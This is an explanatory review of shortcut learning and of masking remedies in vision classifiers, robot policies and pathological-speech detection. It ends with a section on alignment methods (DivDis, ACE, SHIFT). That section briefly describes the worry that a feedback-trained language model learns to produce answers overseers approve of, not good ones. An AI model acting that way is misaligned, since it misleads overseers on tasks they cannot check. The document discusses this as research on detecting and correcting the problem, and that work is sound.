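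The second network, the predictor, is a ViT that applies this mask in every layer. A ViT layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}} + M\right)V .$$

Here $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for how much each patch should draw from every other patch, $V$ contains the patches' information, and $D$ is a scaling constant. The softmax turns each patch's scores into shares that add up to one. If patches $i$ and $j$ are both selected, iFAM sets $M_{ij}$ to 0, which leaves their score unchanged. For every other pair it sets $M_{ij}$ to $-\infty$, which the softmax turns into a share of exactly zero. Selected patches therefore receive no information from the background in any layer, which prevents the leak that occurs in late masking.

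Training can't gradually adjust a yes-or-no selection. iFAM therefore uses the hard mask to compute the prediction and the selector's original, graded weights to compute the corrections, so that training can use the predictor's mistakes to improve the selector.

On swapped backgrounds, iFAM reached 86.2% accuracy, close to the 88.8% of early masking with a segmentation network trained on outlines. The selector on its own, which classifies from late, graded masks, reached 76.8%. On ordinary photographs, iFAM reached 90.4%, about a percentage point below the 91.6% that the 2025 paper gives for a fine-tuned network without masks, but a point above the 89.4% given for such a network in 2023. Any loss of accuracy from iFAM on ordinary photographs is therefore uncertain and probably small.

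The masks did not need to be very accurate. On swapped backgrounds, the selected region's overlap with the true outline (intersection over union) was only 0.69. After training, Aniraj and colleagues could discard patches that differed too much from the typical appearance of their assigned part, which raised the overlap to 0.72 and accuracy by about half a point. They estimate that running both networks takes about 30% more computation than running one ViT when the object covers 30% of the image.

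### Which parts of the design matter

The researchers then removed one element at a time. They tested each version on the birds and on MetaShift, a collection in which most training photographs show dogs outdoors and cats indoors. All the MetaShift test photographs were taken indoors, which makes dogs the harder class.

| Version | Birds, ordinary backgrounds | Birds, swapped backgrounds | Cats and dogs, worst group |
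|---|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM, four parts | 90.1% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| No second network | 89.1% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Graded instead of yes-or-no masks | 90.6% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| One region, no part-shaping losses | 90.3% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| No separate classification loss for the selector | 88.9% | 85.0% | 82.3% |
| Predictor's weights frozen | 89.1% | 83.7% | 85.0% |

Applying the mask early seems to matter much more than making it strictly yes-or-no. The second network made the largest difference, which fits the earlier comparison of early and late masking. The yes-or-no mask, which the paper's title emphasises, added only 0.4 points on swapped backgrounds and 2.3 on the cats and dogs.

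Aniraj and colleagues also trained iFAM to detect collapsed lungs in SIIM-ACR, a chest X-ray collection in which drains and other equipment can act as shortcuts. In the worst subgroup, iFAM's AUC was 0.659, compared with 0.543 for a ViT pretrained on X-rays and fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The selector alone scored 0.481, no better than guessing. Across all the test images, iFAM's AUC was slightly lower than the ordinary ViT's, at 0.921 compared with 0.926.

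A worst-group AUC of 0.659 is still poor, however. Early masking with hand-drawn boxes reached 0.720. GEORGE, a method that looks for hidden subgroups and gives more weight to the difficult ones, scored 0.634 without a mask. GEORGE used an older ResNet-50, so the comparison does not show how much of iFAM's small lead came from masking.

### When the selector learns a shortcut

iFAM guarantees that the predictor uses only the selected patches, but not that the selector has chosen the right ones. If a chest drain predicts a collapsed lung, a selector that learns only from the diagnosis may well select the drain. The predictor would then receive the shortcut without the anatomy, which could be worse than receiving the whole image.

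The selected region can also reveal information about the background it excludes. For example, a selector could drop the bird's tail from the region when it detects water and keep the tail when it detects land. The predictor would never receive a patch of water, but it could infer the background from whether the tail is missing. A brain mask can reveal information about the tissue it removes in the same way. Hard masking does not prevent this, because the selector has already used the whole image.

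iFAM's performance depends on how its selector is trained. Without the part-shaping losses, its accuracy on ordinary birds was 90.3%, slightly above full iFAM's, but its accuracy on swapped backgrounds was six points below full iFAM's, so anyone comparing the two only on ordinary photographs would have chosen the worse selector. The part-shaping losses reduce this risk by building in assumptions about what objects look like, which have to suit the images. For the X-rays, the researchers switched off one of the losses because it assumed that the background lies near the edges.

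Even with these losses, a selector can learn a spurious part if it is given too many parts. With eight parts on MetaShift, one covered indoor furnishings. Each part has a similar meaning throughout the collection, so people can find a spurious one by looking at the masks for a few images, then exclude it without retraining. Doing this raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%, and discarding untypical patches as well raised it to 83.0%. But iFAM with only four parts reached 88.6% without either step, so choosing the number of parts well mattered more.

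On the X-rays, one part mostly covered the centre of the chest, where collapsed lungs seldom show but drains often do. Excluding it raised the worst-group AUC from 0.659 to 0.673 but lowered the average from 0.921 to 0.906. The part evidently contained some information useful for most patients, though the average may also have fallen because drains predict the diagnosis. Also discarding untypical patches raised the worst-group AUC to 0.690 and the average to 0.911. Choosing the part automatically requires validation images that contradict the shortcut, and a small collection may not have enough of them.

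### Robots that learn from a few demonstrations

Labelled data is also scarce in robotics, because a person usually has to guide the robot through each demonstration. A robot policy, a network that turns camera images into movements, learns by imitating these demonstrations. If they all take place on the same table, the policy may come to depend on the table.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, applied a strict form of early masking to policies that learned each task from 20 real demonstrations. SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation network, finds the robot and the target object from short text descriptions. The method then paints the robot one fixed colour, the target another, and everything else black. In a second version, an estimated depth map replaces the target's colour.

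The table gives success rates on a real robot arm, each from 60 attempts. The reaching task used fixed colours and the cabinet task used depth.

| Task | Input | Familiar scene | First changed scene | Second changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a marker | Ordinary images | 61.7% | 21.7% | 25.0% |
| Touch a marker | Repainted images | 88.3% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Close a cabinet | Ordinary images | 85.0% | 45.0% | 48.3% |
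| Close a cabinet | Repainted images | 81.7% | 78.3% | 75.0% |

Repainting greatly improved success in the changed scenes. On the cabinet in the familiar scene, there were only two fewer successes with repainting out of 60 attempts, too small a difference to count as a real loss. The reaching policy also improved in its familiar scene, which suggests that 20 demonstrations were not enough for it to learn which parts of an ordinary image to ignore.

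Success depended heavily on which regions were kept. In a simulated lifting task, the policy succeeded in 98.7% of attempts when the images showed both the robot and the target, but in only 7.3% when they showed the target alone. The policy needs the gripper's position relative to the object, but someone thinking only about what the robot has to pick up could easily mask the gripper out.

A model restricted to the right region can still fail if the region's colour is a spurious feature. Ding and colleagues tested a version that blacked out the background but kept the original colours of the robot and target. When they changed the colour of a simulated microwave, this version closed the microwave door in 12.7% of attempts, compared with 85.3% for the repainted version. Repainting works here because colour doesn't affect how to close the door. It would fail if the robot were told to pick up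 the red block and leave the blue one.

Automatic selection also needed some preparation. In one simulated task, SAM3 did not find the gripper at all until the researchers adapted the model with labelled masks from the training scene. On the real robot, people corrected wrong training masks by clicking on the image.

Other researchers leave the demonstrations unchanged and remove distracting objects only when the robot is working. Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, paint over the distractors in the camera image and report that this raises the success rate from 43.0% to 77.5%. In *LENS* (2026), clutter reduced a policy's success in simulation from 85% to 50%, and removing irrelevant objects restored it to 69%. The remaining gap may be due to imperfect object selection or to the edited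 images impairing the policy. Poor outlines can't explain it, because this test used perfect object outlines from the simulator.

### Whether masks reduce the need for demonstrations

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses masks only during fine-tuning. Like a relevance penalty, its method raises the loss when the policy's attention differs from a mask of the robot and the relevant objects. A separate network, trained on a large set of human annotations, predicts the masks.

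They tested it on five real tasks, with 300 demonstrations of each. The average success rate rose from 27% to 53% when the scene contained unfamiliar distractors, and from 60% to 69% in the familiar scene. Each average covers 150 attempts, so the gain with distractors is clear, but the gain in the familiar scene could be chance. The overlap between the policy's attention and human-drawn masks also rose, from 0.17 to 0.93 in simulation, but the extra loss trains the policy almost directly to increase this overlap, so the success rates are better evidence.

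Sun and colleagues describe the method as improving sample efficiency, but they measured training steps. On long tasks, the policy reached a high success rate in fewer steps. Both versions used the same 500 simulated demonstrations per task, and neither this study nor Ding and colleagues' varied that number to test whether a mask reduces how many are needed. Any reduction would also have to be weighed against the work of annotating masks, although that work could be spread across many later tasks.

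*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) avoids annotation by using the demonstrated actions to learn which inputs to select. The policy receives a list of separate features $s$, such as the position of each object, and multiplies it by a learned matrix $M$ to give $z = Ms$. Each row of $M$ has a fixed total weight, so more weight on one feature leaves less for the others. $M$ is the same for every input, so the selection cannot carry information about a particular scene.

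TransMASK learns its mask from irrelevant features that vary while the demonstrator's action stays the same. If a distractor always sat at the same distance from the target, TransMASK could not distinguish the two from the demonstrations. It therefore depends on varied data, unlike a mask chosen by people. The size of its benefit is unclear because the abstract reports an improvement of at least 30% in changed environments, while the introduction reports about 9%.

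### Changing the demonstrations instead

Researchers can also weaken a false cue by changing which demonstrations a policy learns from. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot learned two ways of taking a book from a shelf, each shown more often with a particular background colour. On a white background, the policy often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book was lying on top, which made the top book fall. Finding the demonstrations that caused the failures and rebalancing the data raised success from 44% to 84% without a mask.

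Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, explain why a very large collection can have the same weakness as a small one. Robot datasets often combine many smaller sets, each from one laboratory with its own cameras, scenes and tasks. Let $u$ be something relevant to the task, such as the object's position, and $v$ something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. For two equally large sets that share no positions and no viewpoints, Xing and colleagues measure the link between $u$ and $v$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and show that it equals

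$$\frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ is the total variety of positions and viewpoints within the two sets, in bits. If each set has one position and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1, its maximum. With four equally common positions and four viewpoints in each set, $C$ is 8 and the link falls to one third. The viewpoint still reveals with certainty which set an image came from, however. Only overlap between the sets removes that clue.

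They showed that overlap helps by fine-tuning π0, a large pretrained robot policy, on two objects that each appeared from only one camera position. When they tested each object from the other camera, the policy succeeded in 20% of attempts and often carried out the task it had been trained on from that camera. They then added demonstrations of a third object from both cameras, and success rose to 75%. The new demonstrations never showed an original object from the other camera, but the camera no longer determined the task, so the policy had to use the instruction. Generating artificial images of the original demonstrations from the other camera raised success to 55%.

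A mask would probably not have solved this problem, because moving the camera changes the position and apparent shape of the robot and the target, and Ding and colleagues' repainted images preserve both position and shape. Masking is better suited to variation in table colour or in the loose objects around the target, which would otherwise require demonstrations on many tables and with many kinds of clutter.

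Adding variety to a dataset can also strengthen a shortcut if what is added varies with the task. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in a simulated dataset from 2 to 10, with no viewpoint shared between tasks, the success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller policy, fell to zero on new combinations of task and viewpoint.

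## Voice recordings: what models learn from the silences

In a voice recording, the region of interest is a stretch of time. Researchers train networks to recognise dementia or a speech disorder from the way someone talks, so the networks should rely on the seconds when the person is speaking. The silences are like the background of a photograph, except that the background noise continues during the speech.

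### Small collections made for other purposes

Every labelled recording needs a person with a known diagnosis, and many methods also need a transcript. *CognoSpeak* (2025), a remote test for early cognitive decline, had recordings of more than 1,600 people but manual transcripts for only 126. *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (Sun, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) notes that some larger English collections of speech by people with Alzheimer's disease are not public. Most studies therefore use the Pitt Corpus, in which about 300 people describe the same drawing, or smaller datasets taken from it.

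The people who made these collections had little reason to keep the acoustics constant. The Pitt Corpus dates from 1983 to 1988, according to *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (2025), long before anyone planned to train networks on it. UA-Speech and TORGO contain speech from people with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speaking. Researchers released them for developing speech recognition, where varied recording conditions can be an advantage.

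*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) documents some of the resulting differences. In a Chilean collection, 16 of the 21 patient files had a low sampling rate, compared with 2 of the 18 control files. A classifier given only whether a file had the low rate would have an AUC of about 0.83. In ADReSSo, a challenge dataset drawn from the Pitt Corpus, 16 control recordings had a constant bit rate, while all other recordings had a variable one.

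Networks that received only the non-speech parts reached an average AUC of up to 0.75 on the Chilean recordings and 0.66 on ADReSSo. Bit rate can explain only part of the ADReSSo result, because identifying those 16 controls perfectly would give an AUC of about 0.60.

### Near-perfect accuracy from the silences of the Pitt Corpus

In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used Pitt Corpus recordings of 168 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease and 99 controls. They separated the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silences using the timestamps in the manual transcripts. They joined each person's silences into one piece, so the network's input did not include the length of each pause.

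For the classifier, they fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, on up to 35 seconds of audio from each person. They ran the same tests on Mandarin recordings of 120 patients and 173 controls from a hospital in Shanghai. The table gives accuracy before and after they reduced steady background noise and evened out the volume.

| Recordings | Everything | Participant's speech | Silences |
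|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, noise reduced | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, noise reduced | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% |

Models identified patients in the Pitt Corpus more accurately from the silences than from the speech. After noise reduction, accuracy on the silences fell to 63.1%, about what a model would score by labelling everyone a patient if the groups kept their original proportions. Noise reduction hardly changed the Mandarin results, which suggests that it removed little evidence of the disease.

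The speech-only score is lower partly because only 155 people had 35 seconds of usable speech, while 260 contributed silences. In a separate experiment with up to 85 seconds of speech, accuracy was 98.1%. Liu and colleagues tested this network, which was trained only on participants' voices, on the interviewer's voice. It still identified the participant's diagnosis in 83.1% of cases, compared with 64.1% in Mandarin. Interviewers may speak differently to people with dementia, but the room and the recorder are a more likely explanation for such a high score.

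### UA-Speech and TORGO

Two years earlier, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, had found the same problem in recordings of dysarthria. They used 15 patients and 13 controls from UA-Speech, and 7 patients and 7 controls from TORGO. (Several of the TORGO scores are possible only with 15 speakers, so one of those counts is probably wrong.)

They separated speech from non-speech by forced alignment, in which a speech recogniser is given the words and finds where each one starts and ends. In UA-Speech this gave an average of 564 seconds of speech and 1,323 seconds of non-speech per speaker. They then tested seven classifiers, each time leaving one speaker out of training and predicting that speaker's group. Three were support vector machines, a standard classifier for small datasets, using different sets of acoustic measurements. Two were convolutional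 networks using spectrograms, which are pictures of how the sound's frequencies change over time. Two used wav2vec 2.0, one with fine-tuning and one without.

| Classifier | UA-Speech, speech | UA-Speech, non-speech | UA-Speech, both | TORGO, speech | TORGO, non-speech | TORGO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, 6,373 measurements | 81.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% | 60.0% | 82.2% | 71.1% |
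| Support vector machine, summary of the spectrum | 81.0% | 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 88.9% | 57.8% |
| Support vector machine, sparsity of the spectrum | 94.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 73.3% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Convolutional network | 95.2% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 53.3% | 77.8% | 68.9% |
| Convolutional network with autoencoder | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 71.1% | 100% | 91.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 95.2% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 60.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
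| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 54.8% | 58.3% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 57.8% | 57.8% |

All seven classifiers did better on non-speech than on speech in UA-Speech, and six did in TORGO. TORGO has so few speakers that one person changes a score by about seven points, but the pattern is too consistent across classifiers to be an accident of one. The frozen wav2vec 2.0 scored close to chance on everything, so although it may have been less sensitive to noise, it did not recognise dysarthria either.

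Schu and colleagues also estimated the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with that of the noise. On average, it was 11 decibels lower for patients than for controls in UA-Speech and 6 decibels lower in TORGO. A weak voice would lower this ratio even in an identical room, so the gap alone does not prove that the rooms or equipment differed, and the non-speech results are better evidence.

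### Why cutting the silences leaves the cue

A simple model of a recording is

$$y(t) = s(t) + n(t),$$

where $s$ is the voice, $n$ is the noise and $t$ is time. During a pause $s$ is zero, so the network receives the noise alone. Cutting the pauses removes the moments when the noise is easiest to recognise, but $n$ is still present in everything that remains. In the Pitt Corpus, reducing the noise lowered accuracy on speech alone by 13 points, which suggests that the speech-only model had been using it.

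Some recording cues may be stronger during speech than in silence. A compression format, for example, can alter the voice. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* therefore warns that a score near chance on the silences does not rule out recording cues in the speech.

In *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, Amiri and Kodrasi (2024) showed that even faint background noise can become a shortcut. They took clean recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 controls, then added a different noise to each group, such as kitchen and living room sounds. The speech was 100 times as powerful as the noise. A convolutional network was 99.9% accurate on test recordings with the same noises and 54.1% accurate on the clean originals. The accuracy of a frozen wav2vec 2.0 fell from 98.1% to 70.3%, so freezing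 the network did not prevent the shortcut here.

### Reducing the noise or exchanging it

Noise reduction seems to have worked on the Pitt Corpus, but it leaves distortions that a network may still learn from. These distortions depend on the original noise, so they can differ between patients and controls. *Exploring In-Context Learning Capabilities of ChatGPT for Pathological Speech Detection* (2025) gives this reason for caution about a noise-reduced version of UA-Speech, but still uses it.

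Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* by adding a different background noise to the recordings of each of four emotions, then cleaning them with one of two speech-enhancement networks. A classifier trained and tested on clean speech recognised the emotion 59.3% of the time, while classifiers trained and tested on the enhanced recordings reached 75% to 85%. The extra accuracy could not have come from the speech, so the enhancement must have preserved the noise cue or replaced it with another.

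Amiri and Kodrasi's alternative is to give each group the other's noise. They extract the noise from the pauses of a patient's recording, repeat it to the right length and add it to a control's recording, and do the reverse for the patient. If $h$ stands for the healthy speaker and $p$ for the patient, the new recordings are

$$\hat{y}_h = s_h + n_h + \alpha_h \hat{n}_p, \qquad \hat{y}_p = s_p + n_p + \alpha_p \hat{n}_h,$$

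where $\hat{n}$ is the extracted noise. The scaling factors are $\alpha_h = \sqrt{P_{s_h}/P_{s_p}}$ and its inverse $\alpha_p$, where $P$ is the power of the speech. They make each noise equally loud relative to the voice in both recordings. Like BackMix, this leaves the background in place but makes it uninformative.

In the kitchen and living-room test, exchanging noise raised accuracy on clean speech from 54.1% to 67.4% for the convolutional network and from 70.3% to 77.3% for wav2vec 2.0. Both models still did better on noisy recordings than on clean ones, so some of the cue remained. This difference almost vanished when the researchers used the exact noise they had added instead of an estimate from the pauses.

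The exchange can also reduce accuracy. When the speech was 10,000 times as powerful as the noise, the exchange lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on clean speech from 77.2% to 69.7%. In the emotion experiment, adding the noises of all the other classes closed the accuracy gap between noisy and clean tests at the lower noise level, but accuracy was about 48%, below the 59.3% possible with clean data.

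### Later tests, and recordings made alike

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, repeated the silence test on five collections with three sets of acoustic features. They measured performance by F1, averaged over the classes in proportion to class size. On TORGO, models given only the silences scored 0.82 to 0.90, while models given full recordings scored 0.72 to 0.87. With the loudness equalised, models given only the silences still scored 0.92. This agrees with the 2022 finding, but holding out a fifth of TORGO's speakers leaves only about three people for testing.

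The other collections gave mixed results. In UCLASS, a collection of stuttered speech, models given only the silences identified the recording location with a score of up to 0.89. In a depression dataset, they scored 0.66 to 0.74, which is weak evidence of a shortcut because labelling everyone healthy would score about 0.66. On smartphone recordings of 37 people, some with Parkinson's disease, models scored only 0.46 to 0.59 from the silences, compared with 0.74 to 0.87 from the full recordings.

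Neurovoz is the most informative of the five, because its makers report recording all 112 speakers, with and without Parkinson's disease, in the same environment with the same equipment. Models given only the silences still scored 0.65 to 0.71, close to the 0.69 to 0.75 for full recordings, so the silence test is needed even when the equipment is standardised. Some quiet speech or breathing may have remained in the silences, or the recording conditions may have differed in undocumented ways.

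Recruitment matters as well as equipment. *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (2025) uses recordings of 158 people from a memory clinic in Nuremberg, where people with and without dementia came from the same pool of patients. DeGrave and Janizek recommended the same remedy for COVID-19 X-rays. It also makes the comparison more realistic, since a clinic has to distinguish dementia from other reasons people seek help.

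Sun and colleagues' results complicate the case for cleaning the Pitt Corpus. They trained models on the original and noise-reduced versions and tested them on the Lu corpus, an independent set of 27 patients and 29 controls. Models trained on the original version performed best, with a macro F1 of 0.745. Applying the same noise reduction to both training and test recordings made up some, but not all, of the difference.

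This is surprising if a network trained on the original recordings mainly learns to recognise noise. But their main model kept its pretrained speech encoder frozen and did about equally well on the original and noise-reduced versions of the Pitt Corpus, so it probably relied on the noise much less than Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned network did. The Lu recordings could also share some of the same cues. With 56 recordings, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain.

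### Pauses are also a symptom

People with Alzheimer's disease often pause while they search for a word. *Integrating Pause Information with Word Embeddings in Language Models* (2025) reports that patients had more pauses of over 0.8 seconds than healthy older people did, though *Screening for early Alzheimer's disease* cites some studies that found no significant difference in the length of pauses. Even so, a model that receives only the speech, with the pauses removed, loses a plausible core feature, much as a lung mask can remove the fluid around the lungs.

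*Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) reports that including silence raised the AUC for detecting dementia by 10% to 15% over speech alone, probably because silence signals hesitation. But a cue from the recording conditions in the silences would produce the same gain, so this comparison does not show how much real ability to detect dementia a model loses when silence is removed.

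A milder restriction is to trim silence only from the ends of each recording. *Enhancing Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Severity Classification with DSSCNet and Cross-Corpus Adaptation* (2025) did this to UA-Speech, which reduced it from about 66 hours to 36. This trimming keeps the pauses within a phrase, as well as the noise during those pauses and under the words.

### Keeping the timing and discarding the sound

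In Alzheimer's disease, the symptom is mostly in the length of a pause rather than its sound. In *Efficient Pause Extraction and Encode Strategy for Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2023) divided each recording into 0.03-second frames and replaced each frame with 1 if it contained a voice and 0 if it did not. Classifiers given only this sequence reached a best accuracy of 65.4% on ADReSS, an earlier challenge set from the Pitt Corpus, and 65.6% on ADReSSo, compared with 62.5% and 64.8% for standard acoustic measurements. The test sets contained 48 and 71 people, so these differences are too small to rank the methods, but the timing alone seems to carry some information.

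The sequence of zeros and ones can still contain a recording cue. The software uses a frame's energy to detect speech, so it may label some pauses in a noisy room as speech. The sequence would then depend partly on the room, just as the outline of a brain mask depends partly on the scanner. Marking the pauses by hand would reduce this risk but take more work per recording.

Another method is to mark pauses in the transcript. In *Leveraging Prompt Learning and Pause Encoding for Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) removed all punctuation from manual transcripts, then used three punctuation marks to represent pauses of under 0.5 seconds, 0.5 to 2 seconds, and over 2 seconds. A language model received only this text, without the audio. For their best combination of models, average accuracy on ADReSS rose from 85.0% to 87.9% when pauses were included. The corresponding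 accuracy was only about 73% with automatic transcripts, which contained many errors and no pause marks.

Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Anchored Paralinguistic Enrichment for Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, tested on one person at a time and found that marking pauses raised accuracy from 89.8% to 91.7% on ADReSS but lowered it from 88.0% to 86.7% on ADReSSo, a difference of two people in each case. Marking unusually drawn-out words as well raised the scores to 95.4% and 91.6%, respectively. Their full system also received the sound of the recordings, so those scores do not show what timing and words could achieve without it.

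## Alignment experiments: choosing which features a model may use

A doctor can point to the lungs as the place where pneumonia shows, and a speech researcher can mark when a person is talking. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, expect cases where the intended evidence is much harder to identify. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) mentions a concern about language models trained on human feedback. If overseers approve of exactly the good answers, a model earns the same reward whether it learns to give good answers or to give answers that overseers approve of. The two rules lead to different answers only later, on tasks too hard for the overseers to check.

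### Labels that fit two rules

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call this a complete spurious correlation. No training example distinguishes the two rules, as in the merged COVID-19 collections. The core rule then saves no bits per example over the other rule in Marty and colleagues' formula, which therefore predicts that the model will learn the simpler rule however many labels there are.

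HappyFaces, a benchmark from the company Aligned AI, reproduces the problem with photographs. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every other face has "SAD", so the labels fit both a classifier that recognises expressions and one that reads the words. A second, unlabelled set includes some pictures in which the face and the word conflict. The challenge is to learn both classifiers from the two sets, after which a person can identify the intended one.

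Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method for such problems called DivDis. It trains one network with several outputs, or heads, and in essence minimises

$$\sum_i L_C(f_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat{y}_i ; \hat{y}_j),$$

where $L_C(f_i)$ is the classification loss of head $i$ on the labelled pictures. The second term is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Every head must therefore fit the labels, but the heads have to do so in different ways. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the head that gets most of them right becomes the classifier. In tests with complete spurious correlations, DivDis with four of these extra labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

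DivDis works best when expression and word conflict in about half of the unlabelled pictures. Expression and word are then unrelated, so the two correct classifiers have no mutual information. If only 10% of the pictures conflict, the correct classifiers agree 90% of the time and share about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, assuming equal numbers of each expression and word. The penalty on mutual information therefore pushes the network away from them.

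Daniels and colleagues' method, ACE, instead trains the heads to disagree only on the pictures where they already seem most likely to, up to a chosen share of all pictures. Across six datasets, ACE with that share set to 10% did best when the two features conflicted in 10% of the examples. With the share set to 50%, it did best when they conflicted in at least half the examples and poorly when they conflicted in fewer. Using ACE therefore requires a reasonable estimate of how often the features conflict, which Daniels and colleagues try to infer from the loss on held-out data.

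### Whether cropping to the face is fair

An easy way to solve HappyFaces is to crop each picture and train one classifier on the face and another on the word. In the online discussion of the benchmark, someone planning a competition asked how to stop contestants from doing this. One person replied that it would be cheating, because contestants would be using their own knowledge of what the features are.

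Another participant agreed that it would be cheating on a test of general ability, but not in a real product. This participant argued that customers would prefer a safety system that included everything its makers knew about the problem, and that building in such knowledge is normal in safety engineering. The benchmark's creators accepted that engineers should use what they know, but said that HappyFaces modelled a later stage, when a system already in use meets a situation its engineers had not foreseen and has to detect that its goal has become ambiguous.

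Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different uses. For someone who needs an emotion classifier, cropping to the face is a sound solution, and a lung mask does the same for an X-ray. But a successful crop is not evidence that a method could have found the ambiguity without help. Cropping also depends on someone noticing the word, and on the word and the face being in different places. The overseer's approval and the quality of the answer don't occupy separate parts of a text, so alignment researchers have looked for something to remove inside the network instead.

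### Removing gender from a profession classifier

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Marks and colleagues found that essentially none of the individual units behind these numbers (the neurons) had a meaning they could interpret in their task. They therefore used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that rewrite the activations as a sum of more specific features. If $x$ is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

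$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed direction for feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reproduction and penalises the total activity, so only a few features are active at once. One feature might respond to female pronouns and another to medical vocabulary. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there were activations, and the error still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

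Their method, SHIFT, lets a person remove features from a trained classifier. They tested it on short professional biographies, using Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A linear classifier on top of the model learned to separate the two groups, and the researchers then proceeded as follows:

1. They estimated how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature's activity were set to zero, which identified 67 influential features.
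2. They inspected each of the 67 by reading the text that activated it most strongly and the words it made the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession.
3. They set those 55 to zero.
4. They retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies with the 55 features still removed.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column in the table gives the share of answers that were correct when scored against the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% means no reliance on gender.

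| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by hand (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

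SHIFT with retraining matched the classifier trained on balanced data, although SHIFT's training labels contained no counterexample to the gender cue. Retraining recovered nearly five points, so most of the initial loss in capability was not permanent. Choosing 55 features by their measured effect on gender predictions, instead of by human judgement, gave the same average accuracy and a lower worst-group accuracy, even though that method requires the balanced data.

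However, a much simpler method, early masking applied to text, did about as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that a classifier on the model's first layer reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group, when it was trained on the biased set with pronouns and gendered titles deleted from the biographies. On the fourth layer, which Marks and colleagues had used, the same deletion gave 86.5%.

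The same analysis separated SHIFT's 55 features by their position in the model. Removing only the 10 that come directly after the model looks up each word gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of the benefit for the worst group therefore came from features close to individual words, and SHIFT may have worked largely because it in effect deleted those words. In that case, it could fail wherever word deletion fails. Removing the 45 later features still raised worst-group accuracy well above the original 24.4%, which is weak evidence that the method can do more than delete words.

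SHIFT has one advantage over deleting words, because a person inspecting the features can discover a cue that nobody had suspected. The critique's main objection is that the test uses gender and profession, which are easy to tell apart, while AI safety researchers would need to separate "doing what the human wants" from "doing what looks good to the human".

SHIFT has since become the basis of a standard test for sparse autoencoders. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), the test removes the features that carry a spurious signal and scores the resulting classifier on balanced data. A high score means that the autoencoder has put the signal in separate features, which people can remove without damaging the rest. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes that autoencoders do poorly on unfamiliar data partly because they learn shortcuts too. It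 finds that masking during autoencoder training improves classifiers built on the autoencoders' features by about two points on one small model.

### Feature-based classifiers with few labels

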